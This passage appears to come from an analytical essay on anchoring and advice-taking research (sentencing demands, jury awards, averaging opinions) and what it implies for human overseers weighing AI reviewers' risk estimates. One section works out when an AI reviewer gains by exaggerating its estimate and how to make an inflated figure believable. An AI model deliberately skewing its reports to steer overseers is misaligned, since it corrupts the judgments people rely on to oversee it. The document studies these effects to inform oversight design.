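The two weights add up to about 0.66. If the remaining 0.34 was the weight students gave to their own view of the case, that view would have averaged 30.5/0.34, or about 89 months. The three weights would then be close to one third each, which is the best combination when an overseer and two advisors are equally accurate and make independent errors. But no group sentenced the defendant without seeing demands, so the 89 months is an inference. The defence's slightly larger weight could be due to chance. If it is real, it may be because the students treated the prosecution's demand as an upper limit.

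The order of the demands made almost no difference to the mean sentence. With the same two demands, the mean sentence was 1.5 months longer when the prosecution spoke first in one pair of conditions (A and D), 0.2 months longer in another (B and E), and 1.1 months shorter in the third (C and F). On average, it was 0.2 months longer (95% confidence interval roughly −4.3 to 4.8, calculated from the published standard deviations). Since the demands were on average 78 months apart, the weights of the first and second demands probably differed by no more than about 0.06. The first demand therefore had between 46% and 55% of the two demands' joint influence. This range is much narrower than in the Prague experiment with foxes and elephants, and it makes a strong primacy or recency effect unlikely.

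These weights do not establish anchoring in the strict sense because, as Imhoff and Nickolaus point out, a judge may reasonably treat both parties as legal experts and their demands as information. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a meta-analysis of 29 studies by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, suggests that information is only part of the explanation. In studies that compared people who saw a number with people who saw none, irrelevant or inadmissible numbers shifted legal judgments by 0.52 standard deviations, almost as much as numbers supplied by one of the parties (0.57). The comparison is rough because the studies used different cases and numbers. The meta-analysis also found signs that published studies overstate anchoring effects in general.

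### Averaging within a person and across people

The mean sentences do not show whether each student averaged the two demands or different students followed different sides. Suppose ten overseers read two reviews of a program, one putting the chance of a serious flaw at 10% and the other at 70%, and all ten enter 40%. In another group of ten, five enter 15% and five enter 65%. Both groups average 40%. But if the company blocks any release with an estimate of 50% or more, everyone in the first group would let the program through, while in the second group the outcome would depend on which overseer made the estimate.

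The two groups would also differ in accuracy. In the earlier example with estimates of 40 and 80 defects and a true number of 65, an overseer who averages enters 60 and is off by 5. If half the overseers adopt each advisor's estimate, their mean is also 60, but their typical error is 20. Individual overseers benefit from bracketing only if they average the estimates themselves.

Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that their students were more like the second group. The demands averaged 90 months in conditions A, C, D and F, but they were 30 months apart in A and D and 126 months apart in C and F. The mean sentences were similar, but sentences varied more when the demands were further apart, with a standard deviation of 30.9 in C compared with 14.1 in A, and 28.4 in F compared with 21.1 in D. Both differences were statistically significant, and across all six conditions the correlation between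 the standard deviation and the distance between the demands was 0.89. The researchers argue that this distance should not have affected the spread if every student had started from the average of the two demands. They infer that some students adjusted from the high demand and others from the low one.

But the spread would also widen if every student averaged the demands and some gave the prosecution more weight than others did. Let q be the share of the weight that a student gives to the prosecution's demand. Leaving aside the student's own view of the case for simplicity:

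sentence = defence's demand + q × (prosecution's demand − defence's demand) + other influences

Differences in q, the weight a student gives the prosecution's demand, matter more when the demands are further apart. Students with q values of 0.3 and 0.6 would give sentences 9 months apart if the demands differed by 30 months, and about 38 months apart if they differed by 126. If q had a standard deviation of 0.19 across students and other influences added an independent spread of 17 months, the sentences would have standard deviations of about 18, 23 and 30 months at the experiment's three distances. The observed values, averaged over the two orders, were about 18, 27 and 30. Since q would average about 0.45, roughly two thirds of the students would give the prosecution's demand between 25% and 64% of the weight. A spread like the one observed could therefore arise even if no student followed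 only one side.

The data do rule out the simplest version of the rival explanation, that each student adopted one of the two demands outright. If about half had adopted the prosecution's demand and the rest the defence's, the standard deviation in C and F would have been about 63 months, twice what it was. Imhoff and Nickolaus make the weaker claim that students started from one demand and then adjusted, which could produce the observed spread. The spread could also arise if students treated the two demands as limits and chose whatever sentence between them seemed right, since wider limits would leave more room for disagreement.

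The individual sentences could help to distinguish these explanations. If there were two groups of students, the sentences in C and F should form two clusters, centred on about 61 and 110 months given the spread assumed above. If everyone averaged with somewhat different weights, the sentences should instead form a single broad peak around 85 months. Imhoff and Nickolaus have published their raw data, so other researchers can check this. Conditions B and E are less useful because their clusters would be only about 30 months apart and would overlap.

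Even a clear pattern would leave some doubt, because researchers cannot tell from a single sentence how a student weighted the two demands. In a better experiment, each person would sentence many cases with varying demands, and researchers would fit a separate regression for each person. Changing the defence's demand would then shift the sentences of someone who averaged the demands, but not those of someone who followed only the prosecution. People who followed the prosecution in some cases and the defence in others would also respond to both demands over the whole series, so researchers would need to check whether individual sentences clustered near one demand or the other.

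Until someone runs such an experiment, averaging with different weights seems at least as likely as Imhoff and Nickolaus's preferred explanation. Compromise was also the most common response in the advice experiments that Helmer and colleagues analysed. Either way, Imhoff and Nickolaus are right that when the demands are far apart, the sentence depends more on which judge hears the case.

### Answering a number with a counter-figure

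Defendants in American civil trials face a related choice when a plaintiff demands a large sum for pain and suffering. They can propose a much smaller sum, attack the demand or ignore it. Defence lawyers often worry that naming any sum will sound like an admission of liability.

*Time Is Money* (Campbell, Chao and Robertson, 2017) followed up the same team's 2016 experiment, in which mock jurors saw a shortened medical malpractice trial. The plaintiff demanded either $250,000 or $5 million. The defence either argued that any award should be no more than $50,000, said nothing about the sum, or called the demand outrageous. The higher demand led to much larger awards. Bystranowski and colleagues list two comparisons from the experiment, with differences of 1.71 and 1.19 standard deviations. Jurors were slightly less likely to find the doctor liable after the higher demand, but the larger awards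 more than offset this. The defence's $50,000 figure did not make jurors more likely to find the doctor liable.

ALFA International's *Anchors Away* (2026), a seminar paper for defence lawyers, reports that the counter-figure reduced awards by 43% compared with silence and by 76% compared with an attack on the demand. Taken literally, these percentages mean that for every $100 awarded after silence, jurors awarded $57 after a counter-figure and about $238 after an attack, which would make attacking far worse than saying nothing. The percentages may instead describe how much higher the other awards were than those after a counter-figure, and the harm from attacking would then be much smaller. On either reading, the counter-figure did best and the attack did worst. The 2016 experiment's own conclusion was more cautious: the responses differed somewhat in their effects when the plaintiff demanded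 $250,000, but none was an effective remedy against the $5 million demand.

Other evidence on counter-figures is mixed. ALFA International also cites a 2002 study by Ellis in which a counter-figure reduced awards and a 2006 study by Decker in which one had no effect. In a mock-jury study described in The Jury Expert, a specific counter-figure tended to keep awards low, especially when the plaintiff was severely injured, and jurors did not necessarily take it as an admission of liability.

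The meta-analysis gives mixed results on whether a counter-figure weakens the effect of the main number. In studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, the main number had an effect of 0.40 standard deviations when a counter-figure was present and 0.63 when it was the only number. In studies that compared a high anchor with a low one, the effect was larger with a counter-figure (1.18) than without (0.84), although that difference was well within chance. Defendants' counter-figures had an average anchoring effect of only 0.24, compared with 0.82 for plaintiffs' demands, but the 0.24 is based on just four results and its confidence interval runs from −0.30 to 0.79.

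The defence's number seems to have less influence in these trials than in the German experiment, where it counted for at least as much as the prosecution's. The size of the gap between the two sides' numbers may explain part of this. A juror who gave equal weight to $50,000 and $5 million would still award about $2.5 million, ten times the plaintiff's lower demand. The plaintiff can always ask for more, and the defence cannot offset this by proposing less than zero. In the manslaughter case, the law limited how far apart the two demands could be.

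Attacking the plaintiff's number without proposing another leaves it as the only figure to consider, which may be why this approach did so poorly. Imhoff and Nickolaus raise a similar problem for German defence lawyers, who must choose in their closing speech between asking for an acquittal and proposing a short sentence. Asking for an acquittal gives the judge no number to compare with the prosecution's. The same could happen if a second AI reviewer criticised the first reviewer's 70% without giving its own estimate, though none of these experiments tested AI advice.

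A large number in an argument does not always have this influence. In the 2017 experiment, 732 people watched a 40-minute trial video. Some heard the plaintiff's lawyer ask for $5 million, while others heard the plaintiff's remaining years of pain expressed as 4,979,520 minutes. The demand for money raised awards. The number of minutes made jurors more likely to find the doctor liable but did not raise awards. A reviewer's direct estimate of the risk may therefore influence an overseer more than other large figures in the report, such as the number of lines of code examined.

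### How closely this resembles a debate between AI systems

Opposing lawyers are much like AI systems in a debate. They know the same case, argue for opposite outcomes and give reasons, and the person deciding knows that each has an interest in the result. They are less like two AI reviewers who are each asked for an honest estimate, because neither reviewer has a side to defend.

The researchers fixed the demands in the sentencing experiment, but in a real trial the parties choose them. Going by the regression weights, a defence lawyer could cancel the effect of a 48-month increase in the prosecution's demand by asking for about 39 months less. Some advisors in the City Manager Game similarly try to offset a rival's figure. The prosecution's demand could also lead the defence to ask for a longer sentence than it otherwise would. Earlier experiments found this effect, although Imhoff and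 Nickolaus doubt that it would occur with experienced lawyers. Speaking first could therefore still help the prosecution, even if judges give both demands equal weight. An AI advisor that sees its rival's number before giving its own might be influenced in the same way.

Sentencing decisions, unlike most debates, don't have a correct answer. Campbell and colleagues describe an experiment in which judges sentenced the same offender to an average of 9.7 years when they had to answer in years, and 5.5 years when they had to answer in months. The unit should not have affected the sentence, but the results cannot show which sentence was fairer. Likewise, the German experiment shows how far the demands shifted the students' sentences, but not whether the sentences became better or worse. The students could also choose any sentence between the two demands, while an overseer in a debate usually has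 to pick one of two answers.

The printed booklet may partly explain why order had no effect. The second demand was on the back of the page with the first, so students could not see both at once but could turn back and reread. They also read extracts from the criminal code before entering a sentence, which may have weakened any extra influence of the most recent number. Imhoff and Nickolaus deliberately allowed rereading because German judges take notes and have both demands in front of them when they decide. Overseers with two written AI reports can also consult both, so the absence of an order effect is more likely to carry over to them than to people who follow a live exchange and have to remember what the first system said.

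## An extreme number beside a moderate one

In the German sentencing experiment, students imposed longer sentences when the prosecution demanded 153 months than when it demanded 105, even though they also saw the defence's lower figure. This gives an advisor a reason to exaggerate. But German law allowed both demands, and a number that people find hard to believe may have a different effect.

### The reversed anchoring effect

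Yan Zhang, Ye Li and Ting Zhu propose in *How Multiple Anchors Affect Judgment* that a second number can reverse the usual anchoring effect. People who see only one number have nothing else to rely on, so a more extreme number shifts their estimate further. If they also see a moderate number, they rely on it more as the first number gets more extreme. Their final estimate can then be less extreme than if both numbers had been moderate.

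Three controlled experiments supported the hypothesis. When people saw one anchor, their estimates shifted towards it, as usual. When they saw a second anchor at the same time, extremely high anchors led to lower estimates than moderately high ones, and extremely low anchors to higher estimates than moderately low ones. The abstract gives the direction of these differences but not their size. The team first presented the paper in 2008, but Li's CV still lists it as in preparation for a journal.

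The team also reports supporting evidence from a natural experiment on eBay auctions in the United States and China. The researchers compared prices that sellers had set instead of assigning prices at random. An auction page can show two prices at once, such as a starting price and a price for buying the item immediately. On such a page, reversed anchoring would mean that a very low starting price leads to higher bids than a moderately low one.

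Low starting prices can also raise bids by attracting more bidders. *When Rational Sellers Face Nonrational Buyers* (2008) reports that bidders in eBay's DVD auctions preferred auctions that already had many bids, even when those bids only reflected a low starting price, and that the winners of these auctions paid more. Extra competition could therefore produce the same pattern as reversed anchoring without changing what anyone thought the item was worth. Sellers who expect strong demand may also be more willing to start low, and the final price depends on the most eager bidders, not on the average person's estimate. The auction data therefore cannot establish the cause, and the case for reversed anchoring rests on the laboratory experiments.

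### When a falling weight produces a reversal

A small invented example shows what a reversal requires. Suppose an overseer's own rough guess at the chance of a serious flaw is 30%, and a first reviewer reports a higher number:

estimate = 30 + w × (first reviewer's number − 30)

Here w is the weight on the first reviewer's number. In one version, the overseer sees only that number. In the other, a second reviewer reports 30%, which makes a very high number from the first reviewer harder to believe.

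| First reviewer's number | Weight when alone | Estimate when alone | Weight beside 30% | Estimate beside 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.50 | 45% | 0.40 | 42% |
| 95% | 0.40 | 56% | 0.15 | 40% |

In both versions, the overseer trusts the first reviewer's number less when it is 95% than when it is 60%. When that number is alone, its weight falls by only a fifth while its distance from 30% more than doubles, so the overseer's estimate rises. When it appears beside the second reviewer's 30%, its weight falls by more than three fifths. This more than offsets the extra distance, so the overseer's estimate drops from 42% to about 40%.

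The break-even weight is 12/65, or about 0.18. With a weight of 0.25, the overseer would enter about 46%, so there would be no reversal, even though the overseer trusts 95% much less than 60%. Discounting an extreme number causes a reversal only if its weight falls proportionally faster than the distance grows. If the weight halves whenever the distance doubles, the number's effect on the estimate stays the same.

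Evidence on single anchors suggests that their effect can level off as they become more extreme. In one experiment in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025), people estimated the likelihood of a recession after seeing one of many possible anchors. Their estimates were most sensitive to anchors in a middle range, and 10% and 80% were clearly outside that range. An AI advisor that raises its estimate from 80% to 95% may therefore add little to its influence, even when no other advisor gives a conflicting estimate.

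The courtroom experiments show that a second number does not always cause a reversal. The German students still gave longer sentences after the higher demand, and in the American malpractice experiment a low counter-figure did not effectively offset the $5 million demand. Mock jurors may not know when a demand for pain and suffering becomes absurd. Likewise, an overseer who doesn't know how often programs fail has little reason to distrust 95%. A reversal also seems unlikely if the second reviewer reports 85%, because that would make 95% easier to believe.

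### How plausibility changes a number's influence

*Follow Your Heart* (Lin and Chen, 2017) tested whether people use a price as an anchor only when they find it plausible. The analysis covered 118 students in Taiwan, who saw an offer for a smartphone costing 10,000 New Taiwan dollars with an accessory for either 150 or 250 dollars. The students then said what they would pay for the accessory once the offer had ended. The accessory was either a vacuum cup, which students in a small earlier test had valued at about 294 dollars, or a pair of headphones, valued at about 953 dollars. Both offer prices therefore looked implausibly low for the headphones.

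On average, students would pay 279 dollars for the cup after seeing the higher offer price and 205 dollars after seeing the lower one. That difference is about three quarters of the gap between the two prices. For the headphones, the averages differed by only 13 dollars. Lin and Chen conclude that the students ignored the implausible prices and relied on their own idea of what headphones cost. But the products also differed in ways other than plausibility, and valuations of the headphones varied about three times as much as valuations of the cup. With about 30 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on the headphones as large as the one on the cup.

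Other experiments suggest that implausible numbers still have some influence. In *Judgment in the presence of multiple conflicting anchors*, the first anchor had extra influence whether or not the anchors were plausible. *Fooling with facts* (2019), a large online experiment, found that predictions varied more when hints were implausible. So if overseers discount a reviewer's 95% moderately on average, some may be dismissing it while others take it seriously.

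The effect of an extreme number may also depend on whether people judge the true value to be above or below it. In two studies with 184 participants in total, Grau and Bohner (2014), in *Anchoring Revisited*, found anchoring when people gave an unexpected answer to that question, such as "higher" for a high anchor. Anchoring was weaker or even reversed when they gave the expected answer. Grau and Bohner argue that people recall facts that support their own answer, so an overseer who thinks "surely less than 95%" would then think of reasons for a low figure. However, part of the difference may follow from the answers themselves, because anyone who says the value is above a high anchor must then give an estimate above it.

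### What strengthens and weakens a single anchor

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study with 1,968 participants, provides the most direct evidence on extreme numbers seen alone. A metastudy varies many features of an experiment within one project, which gives better evidence of each feature's effect than comparing separate studies that differ in many ways at once.

The anchoring effect was larger when anchors were more extreme and when people were under mental load, meaning they had to keep something else in mind while estimating. It was smaller when anchors were less diagnostic, meaning less informative about the right answer. In exploratory analyses, extremity and diagnosticity appeared to be the two most important influences.

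When an advisor exaggerates, those two influences can work against each other. Raising 60% to 95% makes the number more extreme, but less diagnostic if the overseer recognises the exaggeration. An overseer who sees only the 95% has little to check it against, while a second reviewer's estimate of 30% might reveal the exaggeration. The metastudy and the reversed anchoring effect are therefore compatible.

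Mental load might prevent a reversal, since an overseer has to compare the two numbers before discounting one. This is a guess. Time pressure also limits how much people can think, but it did not strengthen anchoring in the experiments by Röseler and colleagues. The metastudy's results best fit the adjustment account and an account based on noise in people's judgments, although the time-pressure experiments counted against steady adjustment.

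Debiasing (any technique intended to reduce the bias) reduced anchoring in the metastudy. A page break between the anchor and the estimate had little or no effect, so moving a reviewer's number to the previous screen would probably not do much to protect an overseer. Rewards for accuracy and directional information, which tells people whether the answer lies above or below the anchor, also had little or no effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* had associated both with smaller anchoring effects, but only by comparing separate studies.

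Another promising technique asks people to make a series of "more or less" judgments instead of a direct estimate. *Multiple anchors and the MOLE* tested it with 62 participants. Their direct estimates correlated with the anchors at 0.27, while their estimates using the technique correlated at 0.02. Bahník and colleagues suggest that a second, opposite anchor can also reduce bias, similar to the older technique of asking people to consider the opposite of the anchor. If so, showing an overseer two conflicting reviews may offer some protection against anchoring on either one.

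### Extremeness aversion

Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons propose in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* that people stay close to an anchor because they dislike making adjustments that feel extreme. An overseer who would have entered 20% without hesitation may feel that 20% is an extreme adjustment after seeing a reviewer's 70%. Unlike the insufficient adjustment theory, this account does not require people to adjust step by step.

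In seven experiments with 5,279 participants, Lewis and colleagues changed how extreme an adjustment felt without giving people any information about the answer. In the sixth and most telling experiment, 1,186 people predicted the total points in basketball games after seeing an expert prediction. They could adjust that prediction by at most five points plus the last digit of their phone number, so the limits ranged from 5 to 14. Everyone saw the same range of numbers but could select only those within their own limit.

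A limit of 5 still allowed people to move by 5 points, so it should not have changed how many people moved at least that far. Yet only 19% did so when the limit was 5, compared with 39% when it was 14. People seem to have avoided moving 5 points when that was the largest move available. Everyone saw the same range, so different scale endpoints cannot easily explain the result. In the fifth experiment, the rewards gave people with tight limits an extra reason to move all the way, but they were still less likely than people with looser limits to move by at least six points (44% against 57%).

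The seventh experiment had no limits. Lewis and colleagues first asked 1,232 people whether the number of hits in a baseball game would be within a certain distance of an expert prediction. People then moved an average of 2.82 hits away from the prediction if the question had mentioned a distance of 1, and 4.03 hits if it had mentioned 9.

Another possible explanation is that people anchored the size of their adjustment on a number they had just considered, such as 1 or 9, or 5 or 14. The results also do not show that people adjusted too little. The expert predictions came from betting markets with a good record, so staying close to them may well have improved accuracy.

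None of these participants saw two competing predictions, but the theory suggests why a second number might help. Someone who sees only 95% has to move 55 points to enter 40%. If a second reviewer has reported 30%, 40% is only ten points from one of the reviews and may feel moderate. This would weaken the influence of the 95%, but it does not by itself predict a full reversal.

### Whether an advisor gains by exaggerating

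Suppose a reviewer believes that the chance of a flaw is 60% but reports 95% to make the overseer more cautious. If the overseer sees no other number, the exaggeration will probably work, though perhaps with diminishing returns. In the invented example, it raises the overseer's estimate from 45% to 56%. But if a second reviewer reports 30%, the exaggeration lowers the overseer's estimate from 42% to 40%, so the first reviewer would have had more influence by reporting 60%.

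An advisor that exaggerates is therefore safest with a number the overseer still finds believable, as the students apparently found the demand for 153 months. An AI reviewer could also make its estimate of 95% easier to believe by describing a specific defect. Experiments that present an anchor without any such reason may overstate how readily an overseer would dismiss the reviewer's number.

Discounting an extreme number makes the overseer's estimate less accurate when that number is right. If the first reviewer has found a defect that makes a serious flaw 95% likely, an overseer who enters 40% is 55 points too low. With only two reviews, at 95% and 30%, the overseer can't tell from the numbers alone which one is extreme. The overseer in the example distrusts the 95% because of a prior guess of 30%, and one who had started at 80% would have distrusted the other reviewer. People likewise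 tend to discount human advisors whose opinions are far from their own.

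## Estimates from several human advisors

To discount an extreme number, a person needs a standard for what counts as extreme. People who have already made an estimate often seem to use it as that standard. *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* (Yaniv and Milyavsky, 2007) reports two experiments on this, in which people revised their answers after seeing several other people's.

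### Two, four or eight opinions

In the first experiment, 170 students estimated the years of 24 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again, with their own answer and two, four or eight opinions, and gave a final answer. A computer had drawn the opinions at random from 90 answers by earlier students. Each final answer with a smaller error than average earned 25 cents. The students never saw the correct dates and knew nothing about the advisors' past accuracy.

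The table gives average errors in years. The last two columns show the errors the students would have made by entering the average or the median (the middle value) of all the estimates, including their own.

| Opinions shown | Initial estimate | Final estimate | Average of all | Median of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.4 | 51.7 | 46.9 | 46.1 |
| 4 | 69.6 | 50.2 | 42.8 | 41.1 |
| 8 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 40.7 | 36.9 |

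Two opinions reduced the students' average error by 27%, and eight reduced it by 33%. Yaniv and Milyavsky attribute the small size of the extra gain to errors that students share, which averaging cannot remove. But the students also missed much of the benefit of the extra opinions. Between the two-opinion and eight-opinion groups, the median's error fell by about nine years, and the students' own error fell by only about four.

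One cause was that students were reluctant to change their estimates at all. They kept their initial estimate in 38% to 40% of cases, although fewer than 5% of initial estimates were correct. The researchers also compared the final estimates with several simple rules. With four or eight opinions, the best match was egocentric trimming, in which a person drops the one or two opinions furthest from their own estimate and averages the rest with it. For students who saw four opinions, the version that drops two missed the final estimates by an average of 27.5 years, compared with 34.2 years for the plain average and 38.3 years for a prediction of no change.

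With only two opinions, the median matched best, but this result is hard to interpret. If one opinion is below a person's own estimate and the other is above it, the median of the three is the person's own estimate. An overseer who starts at 30%, sees 10% and 70%, and takes the median will enter 30%, as would an overseer who ignores both opinions.

The good fit of egocentric trimming is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any rule that predicts small changes will do fairly well when people often make no change. *Individual Belief Revision Dynamics in a Group Context* (Volzhanin, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) reports this problem in a partial replication. In the study, 38 students in Sweden sat together in groups and estimated percentages, such as the share of the country that is farmland, then saw the answers of two to five others and could revise their own. For the first revision, a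 prediction of no change missed by 5.1 percentage points and egocentric trimming by 6.2. A rule that weighted the student's own answer and the average of the others equally, without dropping any answers, missed by 5.7. Egocentric trimming did better than this equal-weight rule over all seven rounds of revision, but it never beat the prediction of no change.

Yaniv and Milyavsky's second experiment tested the effect of distance more directly. For each of 28 questions, a computer gave each of 75 participants two invented opinions, one three times as far from the participant's initial estimate as the other. In a regression, the initial estimate had a weight of 0.49, the near opinion 0.37 and the far opinion 0.16. The far opinion had a little less than half the weight of the near one but was three times as far away, so it still moved the final estimate slightly more.

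These weights can leave an overseer almost where they started. An overseer who starts at 30% and sees reviews of 20% and 60% would move down 3.7 points for the first and up 4.8 for the second, and enter about 31%. Weighting all three estimates equally would give 37%.

Participants who knew more about the subject gave the far opinion a weight of 0.10, compared with 0.23 for those who knew less. The separate weights are uncertain because the computer calculated both opinions from the initial estimate, so all three numbers rose and fell together. On another measure, the less knowledgeable participants used the far opinion more than the near one.

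### Far from oneself or far from the group

Dropping outlying opinions can be a good policy if the group decides which ones are outlying. Suppose an overseer puts the chance of a serious flaw at 30%, and four reviewers report 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%.

| Rule | Estimates dropped | Average of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | None | 60% |
| Drop the one furthest from the overseer's | 75% | 56% |
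| Drop the one furthest from the group's average | 30% | 68% |
| Drop the two furthest from the overseer's | 70% and 75% | 52% |
| Drop the highest and the lowest | 30% and 75% | 65% |

Yaniv and Milyavsky call the rules that compare estimates with the group "consensus trimming". In this example, consensus trimming removes the overseer's own estimate, which egocentric trimming can never do. If the overseer had said 65% and one of the reviewers 30%, the five numbers would be the same, but both single-drop rules would discard the 30% and give 68%. The result of egocentric trimming therefore depends on which of the five people is the overseer. The two approaches differ most when the overseer is the outlier, which is often when the overseer most needs correcting.

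In the first experiment, students who saw four opinions would have had an average error of 40.4 years if they had dropped the highest and lowest of the five estimates, including their own. Dropping the two estimates furthest from their own would have given an error of 50.0 years, almost the same as their actual error of 50.2 years without any rule. With only two opinions, even dropping the highest and lowest estimates did slightly worse than the plain average, since three estimates leave little to trim.

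An overseer who discounts a reviewer for giving an estimate far from the overseer's own assumes that the reviewer, rather than the overseer, is wrong. Other reviewers' estimates provide some evidence about which of the two is wrong.

Consensus trimming works well when most estimates are reasonable and a few are wildly wrong. If one estimate in ten is wildly wrong, four advisors have a 34% chance of producing at least one. Guesses about dates can be off by centuries, but probabilities must fall between 0% and 100%, so a wild one distorts the average less. Yaniv and Milyavsky note that participants in an earlier study by David Budescu and colleagues combined other people's probability estimates by weighted averaging rather than by taking the median. Trimming may therefore help an overseer who combines risk estimates less than it helped the students who estimated dates.

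Yaniv and Milyavsky suggest that people favour their own estimate because they know the reasons for it but not the reasons for anyone else's. Another common explanation is that people overrate their own ability. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* compared the two explanations and found neither adequate. In the same experiment, people often ignored advice when they revised their own estimate but averaged when they combined the estimates of others, even though they had received identical feedback about past accuracy. An overseer who has not yet settled on a figure might therefore weigh two AI reviewers' estimates more evenly.

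### One dissenter among several advisors

People also discount outlying opinions when they have no estimate of their own. Harries, Yaniv and Harvey (2004), in *Combining advice*, asked people to combine several forecasts of the next day's temperature at places in the United Kingdom. They withheld the names of the places, so participants had little basis for an opinion of their own. Participants relied heavily on consensus trimming, in which they discounted the outlying forecasts.

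The main study added feedback, and the outlying forecast could be right or wrong. People easily learned from feedback to discount the outlier more, but they had more trouble learning to stop discounting it. An overseer may therefore need to see a dissenting AI reviewer proved right many times before giving it enough weight.

Discounting a dissenter is a mistake if the majority's estimates are not independent of one another. Suppose three reviewers always make the same errors and report 20%, while a fourth, equally accurate and independent of them, reports 80%. The three count as one source, so the best combination is 50%. The plain average is 35%, and an overseer who drops the outlier gets 20%.

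Lucas Molleman and colleagues (2020) showed people three other participants' estimates and varied how far apart these were and whether they clustered near the person's own estimate or far from it. People revised their own estimates less when the three disagreed more. A single estimate that confirmed a person's own view also greatly reduced the influence of the more distant ones. People's strategies differed a good deal. For an overseer who starts at 30%, one review giving 32% might be enough to cancel much of the influence of another giving 70%.

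Yaniv and Milyavsky also suggest that disagreement may lead people to distrust every advisor and rely on their own opinion. They mention a 2005 report in *Nature* about a proposed ban in India on posting "dramatically different" monsoon forecasts online, which was meant to avoid confusing the public. Hiding one of two conflicting forecasts would also prevent people from averaging them.

### When choosing one advisor beats averaging

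Jack Soll and Richard Larrick (2009) identified three conditions that determine whether a person does better by averaging two sources' estimates or choosing one: how much more accurate the better source is, how often the two sources err on opposite sides of the truth (bracketing), and how reliably the person can tell which source is better.

A short calculation shows how the conditions combine. Let a be the better advisor's average error, b the worse advisor's, and p the chance that the overseer picks the better one. The expected error from choosing is pa + (1 − p)b. If the advisors never bracketed the truth, the average of their estimates would have an expected error of (a + b)/2. On a question where they do bracket it, averaging saves an additional amount equal to the smaller of the two errors. Call the mean saving over all questions G. Choosing then wins when:

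(p − ½)(b − a) > G

Suppose two AI reviewers are off by 10 and 20 points on average. Their estimates bracket the truth on 40% of questions, and on those questions the smaller error averages 6 points. Averaging the estimates therefore reduces the reviewers' mean error of 15 points by G = 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, to 12.6 points. An overseer who picks the better reviewer 60% of the time will be off by 14 points and should average instead. Choosing one reviewer is more accurate than averaging only if the overseer picks the better one more than 74% of the time.

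If the two advisors are equally accurate, the left side of the inequality is zero and choosing one of them cannot beat averaging. If their estimates never bracket the truth, G is zero, and an overseer who can identify the better advisor more than half the time should choose. AI systems with shared errors are closer to the second case than independent human advisors are.

Soll and Larrick found that people often chose between their own estimate and the advisor's when they would have done better to average the two. They may do this partly because they misunderstand averaging. The experiments in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* confirmed that many people believe the average of two judges' estimates is no more accurate than the average judge, which is true only if the estimates never fall on opposite sides of the truth.

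### Confidence from selected opinions

Close agreement can make people more confident even when someone chose the opinions because they agree. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, asked people to estimate the calories in various foods, then revise their estimates after seeing three other people's. Participants read in an on-screen heading that the three opinions came at random from a pool of 100 on half the trials, and from those closest to their own initial estimate on the other half. Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence* quotes this procedure.

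Participants were more accurate after seeing the random opinions, but advice raised their confidence only when the opinions were selected. They also bet on their own accuracy more often after seeing selected opinions (58%) than random ones (42%).

The selected opinions deserved little trust because most starting estimates, right or wrong, will have three opinions close to them in a pool of 100. Participants knew how the researchers had chosen the opinions, so deception does not explain the result. Yaniv and colleagues argue that people pay attention to agreement and neglect how it came about. An overseer could get the same false reassurance by running one AI system many times and reading only the reports closest to their own guess.

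Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, note that people tend to treat agreement as a sign of both accuracy and competence, and that standard arguments about the wisdom of crowds give this inference only limited support. Agreement is almost worthless as evidence in an experiment like the calorie study, but it can be good evidence when the advisors are independent. People therefore need to consider whether advisors are independent as well as whether they agree.

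People can distinguish advisors who share evidence from advisors with separate evidence when the difference is obvious. In *Combining Forecasts From Advisors* (Strueder and Windschitl, 2024), participants used two scouts' forecasts to estimate a doubles team's chance of winning a tennis match. Either each scout had watched a different player on the team, or both scouts had watched both players. In the first of two studies, with 241 participants, the scouts always gave identical forecasts. Participants' estimates were closer to 0% or 100% when the scouts had watched different players.

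The correct combined estimate can be higher or lower than both forecasts, while an average never is. Suppose half of all similar programs have a serious flaw, and two reviewers with independent evidence each report a 70% chance of one. Each report multiplies the odds of a flaw by 7/3, so the combined odds are 49 to 9, or about 84%. If both reviewers relied on the same test results, the second report adds nothing and the estimate stays at 70%. When two AI reviewers report the same figure, the correct combined estimate therefore depends on what each examined.

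Strueder and Windschitl made the scouts' evidence unusually clear, and acknowledge that most earlier studies found people insensitive to independence. They also found that two forecasts in words, such as "rather likely", led to more extreme estimates than two forecasts in numbers, whether or not the scouts had used the same evidence.

The number of opinions may matter too. In two experiments reported in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, people read supporting claims in a simulated social media setting. When there were few claims, repeated support from one source had about as much influence as support from several independent sources. Independent support had more influence as the number of claims grew. An overseer with only two or three AI reports may therefore make little distinction between repeated and independent support.

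Overseers can also make their advisors less independent by sharing their own views first. According to an August 2026 article listed among Soll's publications in Duke University's *Scholarly Works*, people sometimes share their preliminary conclusions when they ask for advice, even though advice improves accuracy most when advisors judge independently. An overseer who tells two AI reviewers "I think the risk is about 30%" may get two estimates that partly repeat the 30%.

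### Preferring advisors who agree

People's preference for agreement also affects which advisors they consult. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments in which 360 participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots or estimated when historical events took place. They worked with two computer-generated advisors in turn and then chose which one to consult on each further question. The advisors differed in accuracy in some experiments and in how often they agreed with the participant in others. In the rest, one advisor was highly accurate and the other agreed with the participant very often.

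Without feedback on the correct answers, participants could tell accurate advisors from inaccurate ones to some extent, but they were biased towards advisors who agreed with them. When they had to choose between accuracy and agreement, participants who received feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate advisor, while the preferences of those without feedback varied widely.

People can reasonably favour advisors who agree with them when they have nothing better to go on, because agreement is a weak clue to accuracy. In the dots task, the researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants' initial answers were right about 71% of the time. An independent advisor who is right 80% of the time would agree with such a participant on about 63% of questions (0.71 × 0.80 + 0.29 × 0.20), while one who is right 60% of the time would agree on about 54%.

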